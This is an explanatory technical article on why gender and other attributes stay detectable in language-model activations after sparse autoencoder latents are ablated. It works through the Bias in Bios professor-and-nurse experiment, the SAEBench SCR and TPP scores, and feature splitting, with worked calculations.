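# Why an attribute remains detectable after its sparse autoencoder features are ablated

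## What ablating a feature removes and what it leaves

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as female pronouns or words about nursing. To stop a model from using a property of its input, such as a person's gender in a program that sorts job candidates, one could therefore find the directions that represent the property and switch them off. Researchers have tried this, but information about the property usually remains in the activations. Basic linear algebra explains much of this result.

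### Activations, probes and autoencoders

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The activation $x$ is the value of that vector after a given layer. An attribute here is a property of the input that someone wants to remove from the activations. It is rarely encoded in a single coordinate of $x$. The usual way to find it is with a linear probe, a linear classifier that computes a score $p \cdot x + c$ from $x$. If the attribute is gender, a score above some threshold means "woman" and one below it means "man", and training picks the direction $p$ that best separates the two groups.

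The SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the basic form, which in the notation used here is

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1 .$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and replaces negative values with zero (the ReLU). Each entry $f_i$ of the output is the activation of one latent, and "feature" in "feature ablation" means a latent. The decoder multiplies each $f_i$ by that latent's direction $v_i$, a column of $W_D$, and sums the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Its first term penalises reconstruction error, and its second, the sparsity penalty, adds $\lambda$ for every unit of latent activation, so that the network learns to represent each input with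 few latents. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation has coordinates. In the residual stream, on average only 54 to 108 latents were active at a time, depending on the layer.

No SAE reconstructs its input perfectly. Whatever it misses is the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$, which gives the decomposition on which everything below rests:

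$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon .$$

This equation holds exactly because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the difference between $x$ and the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, this error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance of $x$.

### Biographies with an unwanted cue

Much of the work on removing attributes uses the *Bias in Bios* dataset. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built it from 397,340 short English biographies, covering twenty-eight occupations, that they collected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They took the occupation label from each biography's first sentence and then cut that sentence, so that a classifier has to infer the occupation from the rest. For a made-up nurse named Nancy Lee, the remaining text describes her degree and her experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. They inferred a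 gender label from the pronouns and caution that a binary label is a simplification that leaves some people out.

The practical concern was unequal treatment in hiring. A classifier built on word counts recognised 71% of the male surgeons in the test set and 54.5% of the female ones. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" narrowed such gaps, but some stayed large. On a sample balanced by occupation and gender, where guessing is right half the time, a new classifier still identified gender from the scrubbed text with 65.5% accuracy using word counts and 68.2% using a recurrent neural network. Words like "husband", "mother" and "women" were among the most informative. So the text itself contains many cues to gender before any language model processes it.

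Marks and colleagues built a harder test from the same biographies. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4% of the time. The classifier had mostly learned to use gender as a cue for profession.

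Ablating latents needs no labelled examples in which profession and gender are uncorrelated. Retraining on balanced data would also help, but it needs such examples, and the aim was to do without them. Marks and colleagues found 67 latents that mattered to the classifier, inspected them by hand, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. One of these was active on female-associated words in women's biographies and made the model more likely to produce "husband" and "née". Ablating these 55 latents raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% without retraining.

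### Zero ablation

Zero ablation sets the activations of a chosen set $S$ of latents to zero and passes the changed vector on. The simplest way to build that vector would be to run the decoder without the chosen latents and hand the result to the next layer. That discards $\varepsilon$ as well, and the model suffers for it: when Marks and colleagues replaced the residual stream with its full reconstruction, ablating nothing, the model's next-token loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58 depending on the layer. Most ablation experiments therefore add the error back:

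$$x' = \sum_{i \notin S} f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon \;=\; x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i v_i .$$

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues add the error back to confine the change to the targeted latents. They leave it out when testing edits to facts about cities and Nobel laureates, because adding it back slightly lowered the scores there. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, state that their interventions also preserve the error term, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) defines ablation as the subtraction on the right-hand side.

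Ablating a latent subtracts its contribution along its direction, but does not necessarily remove everything along that direction. The directions in a dictionary with more entries than $x$ has coordinates cannot all be orthogonal, so other latents' directions overlap with $v_i$, and $x'$ can still have a component along $v_i$ after latent $i$ is set to zero. Removing that component entirely requires projecting it out, which is a different intervention with different side effects.

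Zeroing latents is a weaker operation than pushing them hard in one direction, which is a reason to prefer it in a test. Pushing a few important latents hard can change a model's behaviour even when dozens of others carry the same concept. Karvonen and colleagues argue in SAEBench that zeroing removes a concept's influence completely only if $S$ contains every latent that represents the concept. A failure to remove it is therefore evidence about how the SAE has divided the concept among its latents.

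### The accounting identity

How much of the attribute goes and how much stays is a matter of addition, provided that the probe is linear and sits at the same layer as the SAE. Substituting the decomposition into the probe score gives

$$p \cdot x + c = \sum_i f_i \,(v_i \cdot p) + b \cdot p + \varepsilon \cdot p + c .$$

Now average this over the women's biographies, average it over the men's, and subtract. The terms $b \cdot p$ and $c$ are the same for every biography and drop out. With a bar for a group average and $F$ and $M$ for the two groups, the gap $\Delta$ between the mean scores is

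$$\Delta = \sum_i (v_i \cdot p)\,(\bar f_i^{\,F} - \bar f_i^{\,M}) \;+\; p \cdot (\bar\varepsilon^{\,F} - \bar\varepsilon^{\,M}) .$$

This identity is exact. A latent's contribution is the product of how far its direction points along the probe $p$ and how much more active it is in one group than in the other. Both factors are large for a latent that represents female pronouns. A latent for full stops might point somewhat along $p$, but it contributes almost nothing because it is about equally active in both groups. The identity also holds when activations are averaged over all the tokens of a biography before applying the probe, as is usual, because averaging is linear; $f_i$ is then the latent's average over the text.

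The same product is often used to choose which latents to ablate. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated the professor-and-nurse test and called the product an attribution score. In the version that needs no judge to inspect the latents, they trained a probe on the unwanted cue, ranked all latents by the absolute value of the score, and ablated the top $N$. SAEBench later adopted this version, calling it spurious correlation removal. The classifier being repaired was trained only on examples where the two labels coincide, so it could have solved its task with either attribute, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out.

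For the probe that supplied the scores, then, the effect of the ablation on the gap is known before anyone performs it:

$$\Delta' = \Delta - \sum_{i \in S} (v_i \cdot p)\,(\bar f_i^{\,F} - \bar f_i^{\,M}) .$$

Ablating the latents with the highest attribution removes the largest terms of the sum but leaves the other terms and the error term in place. Ranking by absolute value can also pick latents whose contribution is negative, and ablating one of those widens the gap. Where to stop is a judgement call, since no known rule makes the remaining terms zero. Karvonen and colleagues describe the best number of latents to ablate, $N$, as an open problem and found that larger models needed more. The main results in SAEBench use 20 because a person can still inspect that many by hand.

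### A worked example

In an invented example, the probe separates women's biographies from men's by a gap of 4.0, and a researcher ablates the three latents with the highest scores.

| Part of the activation | Contribution to the gap | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Selected latent 1 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Selected latent 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Selected latent 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Forty unselected latents together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
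| Reconstruction error | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 4.0 | 0.9 |

Ablating the selected latents leaves 22.5% of the gap (0.9), even though the selection looks excellent. The forty latents left behind contribute only 0.0125 each on average, less than a hundredth of the largest latent's contribution, and few people would read that far down a ranked list.

To convert the gap into accuracy, we can assume that the scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that the groups are equally large, and that the threshold is midway between the two means. Each mean is then half a gap from the threshold, and accuracy is $\Phi(\Delta/2)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Accuracy is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, before the ablation and $\Phi(0.45)$, about 67%, afterwards, with the threshold moved to the new midpoint. The ablation removed more than three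 quarters of the gap, but the probe kept over a third of its advantage over guessing. Also ablating all forty of the smaller latents would leave the gap of 0.4 from the error, which gives an accuracy of 57.9%. For accuracy to fall to 51%, the gap would have to shrink to 0.05.

The 67% accuracy depends on moving the threshold. Suppose the three ablated latents are active only in women's biographies. Removing them lowers the women's mean score by 3.1 and leaves the men's unchanged, so with the old threshold the probe misclassifies most women as men. Its accuracy drops to about 56%, even though the gap between the groups is still the 0.9 that gave 67% with the moved threshold. A fixed probe, trained before the ablation, can therefore make the removal look more thorough than a probe trained afterwards would.

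The 67% figure assumes that the spread stays at 1. The ablated latents probably also accounted for some of the variation within each group, and if that variation shrinks while the gap stays at 0.9, the accuracy would be higher than 67%. Training a new probe could also yield a different direction, along which the remaining difference is larger relative to the noise.

### Where the attribute can remain

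Two of the places where information about the attribute remains, the unselected latents and the reconstruction error, are rows in the table. The unselected latents can hold a considerable share of it when the SAE has split the attribute among many narrow latents, each too weak to be selected. The reconstruction error keeps its share because the procedure adds the error back unchanged.

A ranking by group averages is particularly likely to miss absorbing latents, which carry the attribute only on certain inputs where the general latent is inactive. If an absorbing latent is active in 2% of the women's biographies and adds 3.0 to the score there, it adds only 0.06 to the gap and ranks too low to be selected. In those biographies, though, it may carry most of the cue.

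The identity does not cover other positions or other layers. A transformer copies information between token positions, so an ablation at one position may come after the information has been copied elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues note in SAEBench that, in a task about the first letter of a word, ablating latents at the word's own position in later layers has no effect on the answer, because the model has already moved the information to the final position. Conversely, Guo and colleagues prove that a linear probe that reads only the final position predicts no change from ablating a latent that is never active there, no matter how much the ablation changes the model's output.

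That output depends on $x$ through all the remaining layers, which are not linear, and attribution to a probe predicts it poorly. Guo and colleagues ablated single latents in four pairings of a language model with an SAE and recorded whether the probability of the model's answer rose or fell. When the probability changed, linear probes fitted to it correctly predicted the direction in 17 to 35% of cases, compared with 91 to 97% for the model's own gradients. Their prompts did not concern gender, but the problem is general. The sum that fully accounts for a probe's score at one layer does not account for what later layers compute from the words "husband" and "mother" elsewhere in the text.

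## Not relying on an attribute versus not containing it

An ablation can stop a classifier from using gender and still leave gender easy to read from the activations. The best-known results on ablating SAE latents are good evidence about what one particular classifier uses, but much weaker evidence about how much gender information remains.

### Three meanings of "removed"

Someone who reports that an ablation removed gender may mean that a given classifier no longer relies on it, that no linear probe can detect it, or that nothing can detect it. These claims differ in strength and need different tests.

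Reliance is the degree to which a classifier's output depends on the attribute. A classifier that sorts biographies into professors and nurses does not rely on gender if, within each profession, it misclassifies men and women equally often. Reliance depends on the classifier as much as on the activations. If a linear classifier's weight vector $w$ is orthogonal to the difference between the women's and men's average activations, the average score is the same for both groups, however large that difference is.

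Whether a linear probe can detect gender depends only on the activations. With the usual training losses, the best linear probe does no better than a constant guess exactly when the two groups have the same average activation. In that case, the gap $\Delta$ between the groups' mean scores is zero along every direction $p$. Ablating the latents that rank highest for one probe shrinks the gap along that probe's direction but doesn't necessarily shrink it along others.

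A nonlinear classifier can detect gender even when men's and women's activations have the same average. Suppose that along some direction all the men's activations lie near 0, while half of the women's lie near 2 and half near −2. Both averages are 0, so training a linear probe yields no information about gender, but a small network that measures the distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly. Gender is undetectable by any classifier only if the activations have the same distribution in both groups. The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so the model may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

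If nothing can read gender from $x'$, then no classifier that receives only $x'$ can rely on it. But $x'$ may still contain gender even if a classifier doesn't rely on it, because a classifier may ignore information it receives. An ablation could remove gender entirely and keep profession intact only where the two are unrelated, and in many real populations they are related. Where most nurses are women, for example, anything that reveals a person's profession also reveals something about their gender. This is one reason to test on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

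### What the professor-and-nurse experiment measured

Marks and colleagues call their method SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They used SAEs for the residual stream and for the attention and feed-forward outputs of each layer of Pythia-70M. Before inspecting any latents, they automatically estimated how much setting each one to zero would change the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, and kept the 67 with large estimated effects. This step selects latents that the classifier relies on, so it excludes those that encode gender but hardly affect the classifier, and they survive the ablation.

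The first two columns of figures below give their results for several classifiers, all on balanced test data. The "match with gender" is the share of biographies for which the classifier answered "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. The last two columns are calculated from the first two. "Usual" biographies are those of male professors and female nurses, the only kinds in the original training data, and "reversed" biographies are those of female professors and male nurses.

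| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Match with gender | Accuracy on usual biographies | Accuracy on reversed biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| After ablating 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| After ablating 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

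The arithmetic also reveals what the gender column measures. Let $A_u$ be the accuracy on usual biographies and $A_r$ the accuracy on reversed ones. On a usual biography the answer matches gender when it is right about profession, and on a reversed biography it matches gender when it is wrong. With equally large groups, profession accuracy $P$ and the match with gender $G$ are therefore

$$P = \frac{A_u + A_r}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{A_u + (1 - A_r)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A_u - A_r}{2}.$$

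The distance of $G$ from 50% is half the difference between the two accuracies, which is a sensible measure of reliance. The original classifier did far worse on reversed biographies because it used gender, and the ablation closed most of the difference. Some reliance remained. Marks and colleagues report an accuracy of 76.0% for the worst of the four groups after the ablation, and the averages in the table imply that this was one of the two reversed groups.

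The column is useless as a measure of leakage. A perfect classifier of profession has $A_u = A_r = 1$, so its match with gender is 50% by construction, whatever its input contains. The oracle, which Marks and colleagues trained on balanced biographies with correct profession labels, comes close to this. They ablated nothing, so every gender cue in the original activations was still there, yet the oracle's match with gender was 49.4%, lower than after any of the ablations. A classifier that answered "nurse" for everyone would also score 50%.

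Two of their other comparisons also concern reliance. In the first, they used gender labels from the balanced set, rather than their own judgement, to choose which 55 of the 67 latents to ablate. The classifier's predictions matched profession 88.5% of the time and gender 54.3% of the time, almost the same as when they used their own judgement. Human judgement was therefore about as good as labels for choosing latents, but both choices were made from a list that depended on the classifier. In the second, they adapted concept bottleneck probing, which gives the classifier only the activation's similarity to a set of concept vectors. Its predictions matched gender 60.1% of the time, without any change to the model's activations.

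Marks and colleagues claim that SHIFT almost entirely removed the classifier's dependence on gender, and the table supports that. It is less certain how far the result extends to harder attributes. The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is too simple to validate the method, since latents that respond only to specific words would be enough to do well.

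### What the retraining step adds

The strongest evidence about leakage in this experiment comes from an optional last step, in which Marks and colleagues trained the ablated classifier further on the original biographies. Gender predicts the label perfectly in these biographies, and the first round of training on them had produced a classifier that mostly followed gender. In the second round, profession accuracy rose to 93.1% and the match with gender fell to 52.0%.

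If the ablation had only disrupted the old classifier's way of detecting gender, the new training could have produced a classifier that detected it another way. The new classifier did not rely much on gender, so any remaining gender signal must have been weak compared with the profession signal. A simple model gives an idea of how weak.

Suppose that the activations provide one score for profession and one for gender. Within each group both scores follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the gaps between the group means are $\Delta_P$ for profession and $\Delta_G$ for gender. In the training biographies the two cues always agree. The best linear classifier for those biographies adds the two scores, each weighted by its gap. On balanced data its accuracies are

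$$A_u = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\Delta_P^2 + \Delta_G^2}}{2}\right), \qquad A_r = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta_P^2 - \Delta_G^2}{2\sqrt{\Delta_P^2 + \Delta_G^2}}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ as in the earlier worked example. A separate probe for gender, trained on the same activations, has an accuracy of $\Phi(\Delta_G/2)$. With the profession gap at 3.15, the model gives these figures:

| Remaining gender gap | Profession accuracy of the retrained classifier | Its match with gender | Accuracy of a separate gender probe |
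|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 94.0% | 50.5% | 59.9% |
| 1.0 | 93.1% | 52.0% | 69.1% |
| 2.0 | 87.8% | 59.1% | 84.1% |

The row for a gender gap of 1.0 matches both published figures to the decimal because the profession gap of 3.15 was chosen to fit them. In that row, a gender probe would still be right 69.1% of the time. Fitting the same formulas to the original classifier gives a gender gap of about 3.9 and a profession gap of about 2.9. Under this model, the ablation removed roughly three quarters of the gender gap and left the profession gap about the same.

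The retrained classifier is poor at detecting small remainders because its visible reliance on gender shrinks faster than the gender gap. The quantities inside $\Phi$ for usual and reversed biographies differ by $\Delta_G^2 / \sqrt{\Delta_P^2 + \Delta_G^2}$. While the gap is small, this difference shrinks with the square of the gap, because a weak cue receives a small weight and then also contributes little through that weight. A gender probe's advantage over guessing shrinks only in proportion to the gap, so halving a small gap leaves the probe with about half its advantage but cuts the classifier's visible reliance on gender to about a quarter.

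The calculation shows only that the published figures are compatible with both substantial leakage and almost none. It does not estimate the leakage in Pythia-70M, because real scores are neither independent nor exactly bell-shaped, and training may not find the best weights. The 52.0% match is also close enough to the oracle's 49.4% that the true remainder could be very small. A new gender probe trained on the ablated activations would help distinguish substantial leakage from almost none, but Marks and colleagues' published results table does not include one.

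### Two benchmark scores built on the experiment

Two of the scores that SAEBench uses to compare SAEs come from this experiment. The score for spurious correlation removal (SCR), the automated version of the test, measures how far the ablation moves the biased classifier towards the accuracy of one trained on the intended label:

$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}.$$

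Here $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the classifier's accuracy on the intended label before the ablation, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of the classifier trained on the intended label. SAEBench uses four pairs of professions, such as surgeons and psychologists, with gender as the unwanted cue. It also uses four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, such as books and CDs, where the unwanted cue is whether the review is positive.

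Applying the formula to the accuracies that Marks and colleagues reported gives $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or 0.86, for the ablation alone and 1.00 with retraining. A score of 1 means only that the classifier matches the accuracy of the oracle, whose input still contains all the original gender information. A low score is also ambiguous, because the ablation may have missed much of the unwanted cue, or it may have removed the cue but also damaged the profession signal.

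SCR needs data with two labels that can be made to coincide. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only a dataset with several classes, for example biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. For each class $j$ there is a probe that separates it from the rest with accuracy $A_j$. The test ablates the latents that contribute most to class $i$ and then measures the accuracy $A_{i,j}$ of every probe $j$:

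$$S_{\mathrm{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i = j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

If ablating the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, dentists contribute 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23 to the score. Each drop here is the accuracy before ablation minus the accuracy after it. SAEBench prints these two accuracies in the opposite order, which would give a successful ablation a negative score, but the order used here fits its description of a high score as good.

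Karvonen and colleagues designed SCR and TPP to test whether a small set of an SAE's latents captures a whole concept (completeness) and whether different concepts occupy different latents (isolation). Another SAEBench test, for unlearning, sets 10 or 20 latents to negative values whenever they become active. It follows Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), who found in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* that zeroing latents was ineffective for making a model forget hazardous biology and that they needed negative values. SCR and TPP use zeroing because it removes a concept's influence only if the chosen set contains every latent that represents the concept.

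If the probe still detects the attribute after the ablation, that is good evidence that the set of latents was incomplete. A successful ablation is weaker evidence that the set was complete, because the test measures only the latents' influence on one probe. A small set can contain nearly everything this probe uses while other latents encode the attribute along directions to which the probe gives little weight. Both tests also add back the reconstruction error, including any part of the attribute it contains.

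Both tests use fixed probes, so a threshold set before ablation can exaggerate how much of the attribute was removed, as in the earlier worked example. This matters most for TPP, which picks only latents that raise the score for the target class. TPP counts the whole loss of accuracy as a success, although moving the threshold could recover part of it.

### How far the scores can be trusted

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined six SAEBench tests in 2026 and recommends against using SCR or TPP to compare SAEs, partly because the scores are noisy. It ran each test five times with different random seeds on a single SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. With 50 latents ablated, the mean TPP score was 0.094, and two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. SCR varied less relative to its mean,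 which was 0.174 with 10 latents ablated and 0.351 with 500. The smallest reliable differences were 0.031 and 0.086, respectively. Ablating 500 latents therefore recovered only about a third of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and the oracle.

Training an SAE for longer should not make it worse at representing concepts. Karvonen and colleagues used this assumption to check their two scores in 2024, and both rose on average during training. The audit trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, compared with roughly 200 million in the 2024 experiments. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as training went on. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs with only 10 latents ablated. The two findings may be compatible, because the 2024 experiments used a different layer and a different number of latents, and may have covered only an initial rise that longer training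 reverses. But a score that can rise or fall during training depending on such choices is weak evidence that one SAE isolates gender better than another.

The most telling test used artificial activations, whose true features are known. The audit built them from 16,384 directions, trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, and compared every SAE's scores with how closely its directions matched the true ones. It also included a perfect SAE, whose dictionary was the first 4,096 true directions and whose output was the exact feature activations. With 10 latents ablated, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

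Across the trained SAEs, the rank correlation between SCR and the match with the true directions was 0.65 with 10 latents ablated, but −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. At the larger settings, SAEs that matched the true directions better tended to score worse. For TPP, the correlation was about zero with 10 latents, and at every setting it was higher for features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn than for features they should have learned.

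The perfect SAE may rank low because the test always ablates ten latents. Its dictionary has exactly one latent for the unwanted feature, so it needs only one ablation, and the other nine can only do harm or make no difference. The audit does not test this explanation, and its artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that matter. Its results still undercut any direct inference from a score to how completely a feature was removed. The perfect SAE holds the whole unwanted feature in a single latent by design, and the SCR score does not reflect this.

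*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the two scores can differ. Much of a transformer layer's activation is information carried forward from earlier layers. The researchers predicted each selected layer's activation from the previous selected layer with a linear map plus a constant, and trained SAEs only on the prediction error. They compared these with ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B and four sparsity levels. When they ablated latents at all four layers together, the new SAEs had higher TPP scores at three sparsity levels and about the same score at the fourth.

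The ordinary SAEs scored higher on SCR at every sparsity level, whether the layers shared one ablation budget or each had its own. The gap was widest when each SAE used 160 latents at a time and each layer had its own budget, with the ordinary SAEs scoring −0.013 and the new ones −0.124. The highest of the sixteen average scores was only 0.045. Half were negative, which means that the ablation made the biased classifier less accurate on the intended label.

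Poduval and colleagues suggest that jointly ablating the new SAEs' latents also removes signal that the classifier needs. If so, TPP and SCR scores could diverge because they penalise different kinds of damage. TPP subtracts damage to the probes for other classes of the same type, such as other professions, while SCR penalises damage to the profession signal when the target is gender. An SAE can separate dentists from architects and still mix gender with profession, so a higher TPP score is not evidence that an ablation would remove gender more cleanly.

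### Information that no small set of latents reveals

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They trained Pythia-160M for five rounds on text that the previous round's model had written, and compared it with a copy trained on real text. They adapted the original SAE to each model. By the fifth round, SCR was worse for the self-trained model at most numbers of ablated latents, but the difference in TPP stayed near zero or changed sign.

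The probing results are more direct evidence of whether the attribute is present. Even after the SAE had adapted to the self-trained model, linear probes that used only the one, two or five most informative latents did worse on that model than on the comparison model. Probes that used all the latents did about equally well on both. The information was still in the SAE's output but was less concentrated in a few latents. In Gemma-2-2B, adapting the SAE largely reversed the drop in performance, so this spreading does not always happen.

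Gupte and colleagues explain how it can happen with a simplified autoencoder that has no sparsity penalty. Let $z$ be the vector of latent activations and $W$ the matrix of decoder directions, and replace $W$ by $WQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The latent activations become $z' = Q^\top z$. The reconstruction does not change, because

$$WQ\,z' = WQQ^\top z = Wz .$$

A linear probe on the full vector also works equally well after the rotation, because a probe with weights $Q^\top a$ computes the same number from $z'$ as a probe with weights $a$ computes from $z$. But a concept that occupied one coordinate of $z$ may occupy many coordinates of $z'$. Zeroing the most informative latent then removes only a fraction of the concept, even though the rotation did not change how much information the activations contain. A sparsity penalty restricts such rotations in a real SAE, but it does not force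 each human concept into its own latent.

### A model that stops writing French

A model's behaviour can also show the difference between reliance and presence, without any probe. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 study of Google's Gemma 3, tested how suppressing latents specific to a language affects the model's command of it. Ablating one French-specific latent suppressed the model's ability to produce French but left intact its comprehension of French and its results on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions.

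The model still understood French in the comprehension tests after the ablation, so it must have retained usable information about the language. Its output alone might have suggested that the ablation had removed this information. According to the study, such interventions change what a model tends to output without removing the information it contains.

The latent may have carried only part of a broader representation of French, in which case the ablation was incomplete. Or it may have represented something narrower, such as the decision to write in French, which the ablation could have removed completely without affecting comprehension. The study's finding that the model produces and understands French through separable mechanisms fits the narrower reading. So even when a label such as "French" or "female" accurately describes the texts that activate a latent, ablating the latent may not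 remove everything the label covers.

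## Feature splitting: one attribute spread over many latents

Feature splitting is a common reason why a latent captures only part of what its label describes. A larger SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller SAE for the same activations has one broad latent. For example, a small SAE trained by Bricken and colleagues (2023) had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Ablating the latent for letters would leave the other two untouched.

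### Why wider dictionaries split concepts

Splitting can make an SAE's activations sparser, so training for sparsity can encourage it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every input, and a blue square activates two of them, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one.

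Combining two attributes in one latent reduces the sparsity penalty. Suppose the directions for blue and square are orthogonal and every decoder direction has length 1. Two separate latents each need an activation of 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" latent points halfway between the two directions and needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is the same, so training favours the combined latents even though they add no information. SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations have no such penalty, but a combined latent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

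Removing "blue" from the six-latent SAE takes one ablation. In the nine-latent SAE it takes three, and each of them also removes a shape.

Some of the extra latents in a wider SAE are new, rather than fragments or combinations of old ones. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and copied latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the reconstruction error, so they held information that the smaller SAE had missed. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 of these compared with the 768-latent SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". Latents above the threshold tended to increase the error, because the smaller SAE then represented the same thing twice.

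Widening the SAE may therefore make gender both easier and harder to remove. It can move gender information out of the reconstruction error and into latents that can be ablated, but it can also spread the gender information already in latents across more of them.

To see what the latents of a wide SAE consist of, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It approximates each direction $v_i$ as a sum of a few shared directions $u_k$, the meta-latents:

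$$v_i \approx \sum_k a_{ik}\,u_k + \text{constant}.$$

The meta-SAE used 2,304 meta-latents to represent 49,152 latents, with about four active for each latent. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

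If one meta-latent represents "female", it can be part of latents that a person would label "nurse" or "actress". Ablating only the latents labelled "female" would leave the "female" component of these other latents in place. This is an inference from the decomposition, and Leask and colleagues do not test it for gender. Their decomposition is also incomplete, since the meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

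### The tail below the cut-off

Selecting the top $N$ latents by attribution works well when a few latents account for most of the gap between the groups' mean scores. Splitting and combination instead spread the gap over many latents, each accounting for a little of it.

Suppose that one latent carries 60% of the gap and a hundred others carry 0.4% each. Ablating the top 20 removes the large latent and 19 small ones, or 60 + 19 × 0.4 = 67.6% of the gap. Ablating the top 50 removes 79.6%, leaving 51 latents active with the other 20.4%. The small latents all have the same score, so the ranking provides no natural cutoff among them.

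That 20.4% is more useful to a probe than it sounds. Say that each remaining latent separates women's biographies from men's by 0.2 standard deviations. On its own, such a latent allows an accuracy of only 54%. A fresh probe, trained after the ablation, can add up all 51. The differences between the groups then add up in full, but if the noise in each latent is independent, the standard deviation of the sum grows only with the square root of their number. The combined separation is

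$$\frac{51 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{51}} = 0.2\sqrt{51} \approx 1.43,$$

and the accuracy is $\Phi(1.43/2)$, or about 76%.

With the same assumptions and the best linear probe, a latent's share of the gap is proportional to the square of its separation. The large latent has 150 times the share of a small one, so its separation is $0.2\sqrt{150}$, or about 2.45 standard deviations.

| Latents ablated | Share of the gap removed | Latents left | Accuracy of a fresh probe |
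|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 101 | 94.3% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 100 | 84.1% |
| 20 | 67.6% | 81 | 81.6% |
| 50 | 79.6% | 51 | 76.2% |
| 90 | 95.6% | 11 | 63.0% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 1 | 54.0% |

In general, if a share $r$ of the gap remains, the fresh probe keeps $\sqrt{r}$ of its original separation. With 20.4% of the gap left, it keeps 45%, because the ablation removes the latents' noise as well as their signal. If the spread of the scores were held fixed, as in the earlier worked example, accuracy would be only about 63%.

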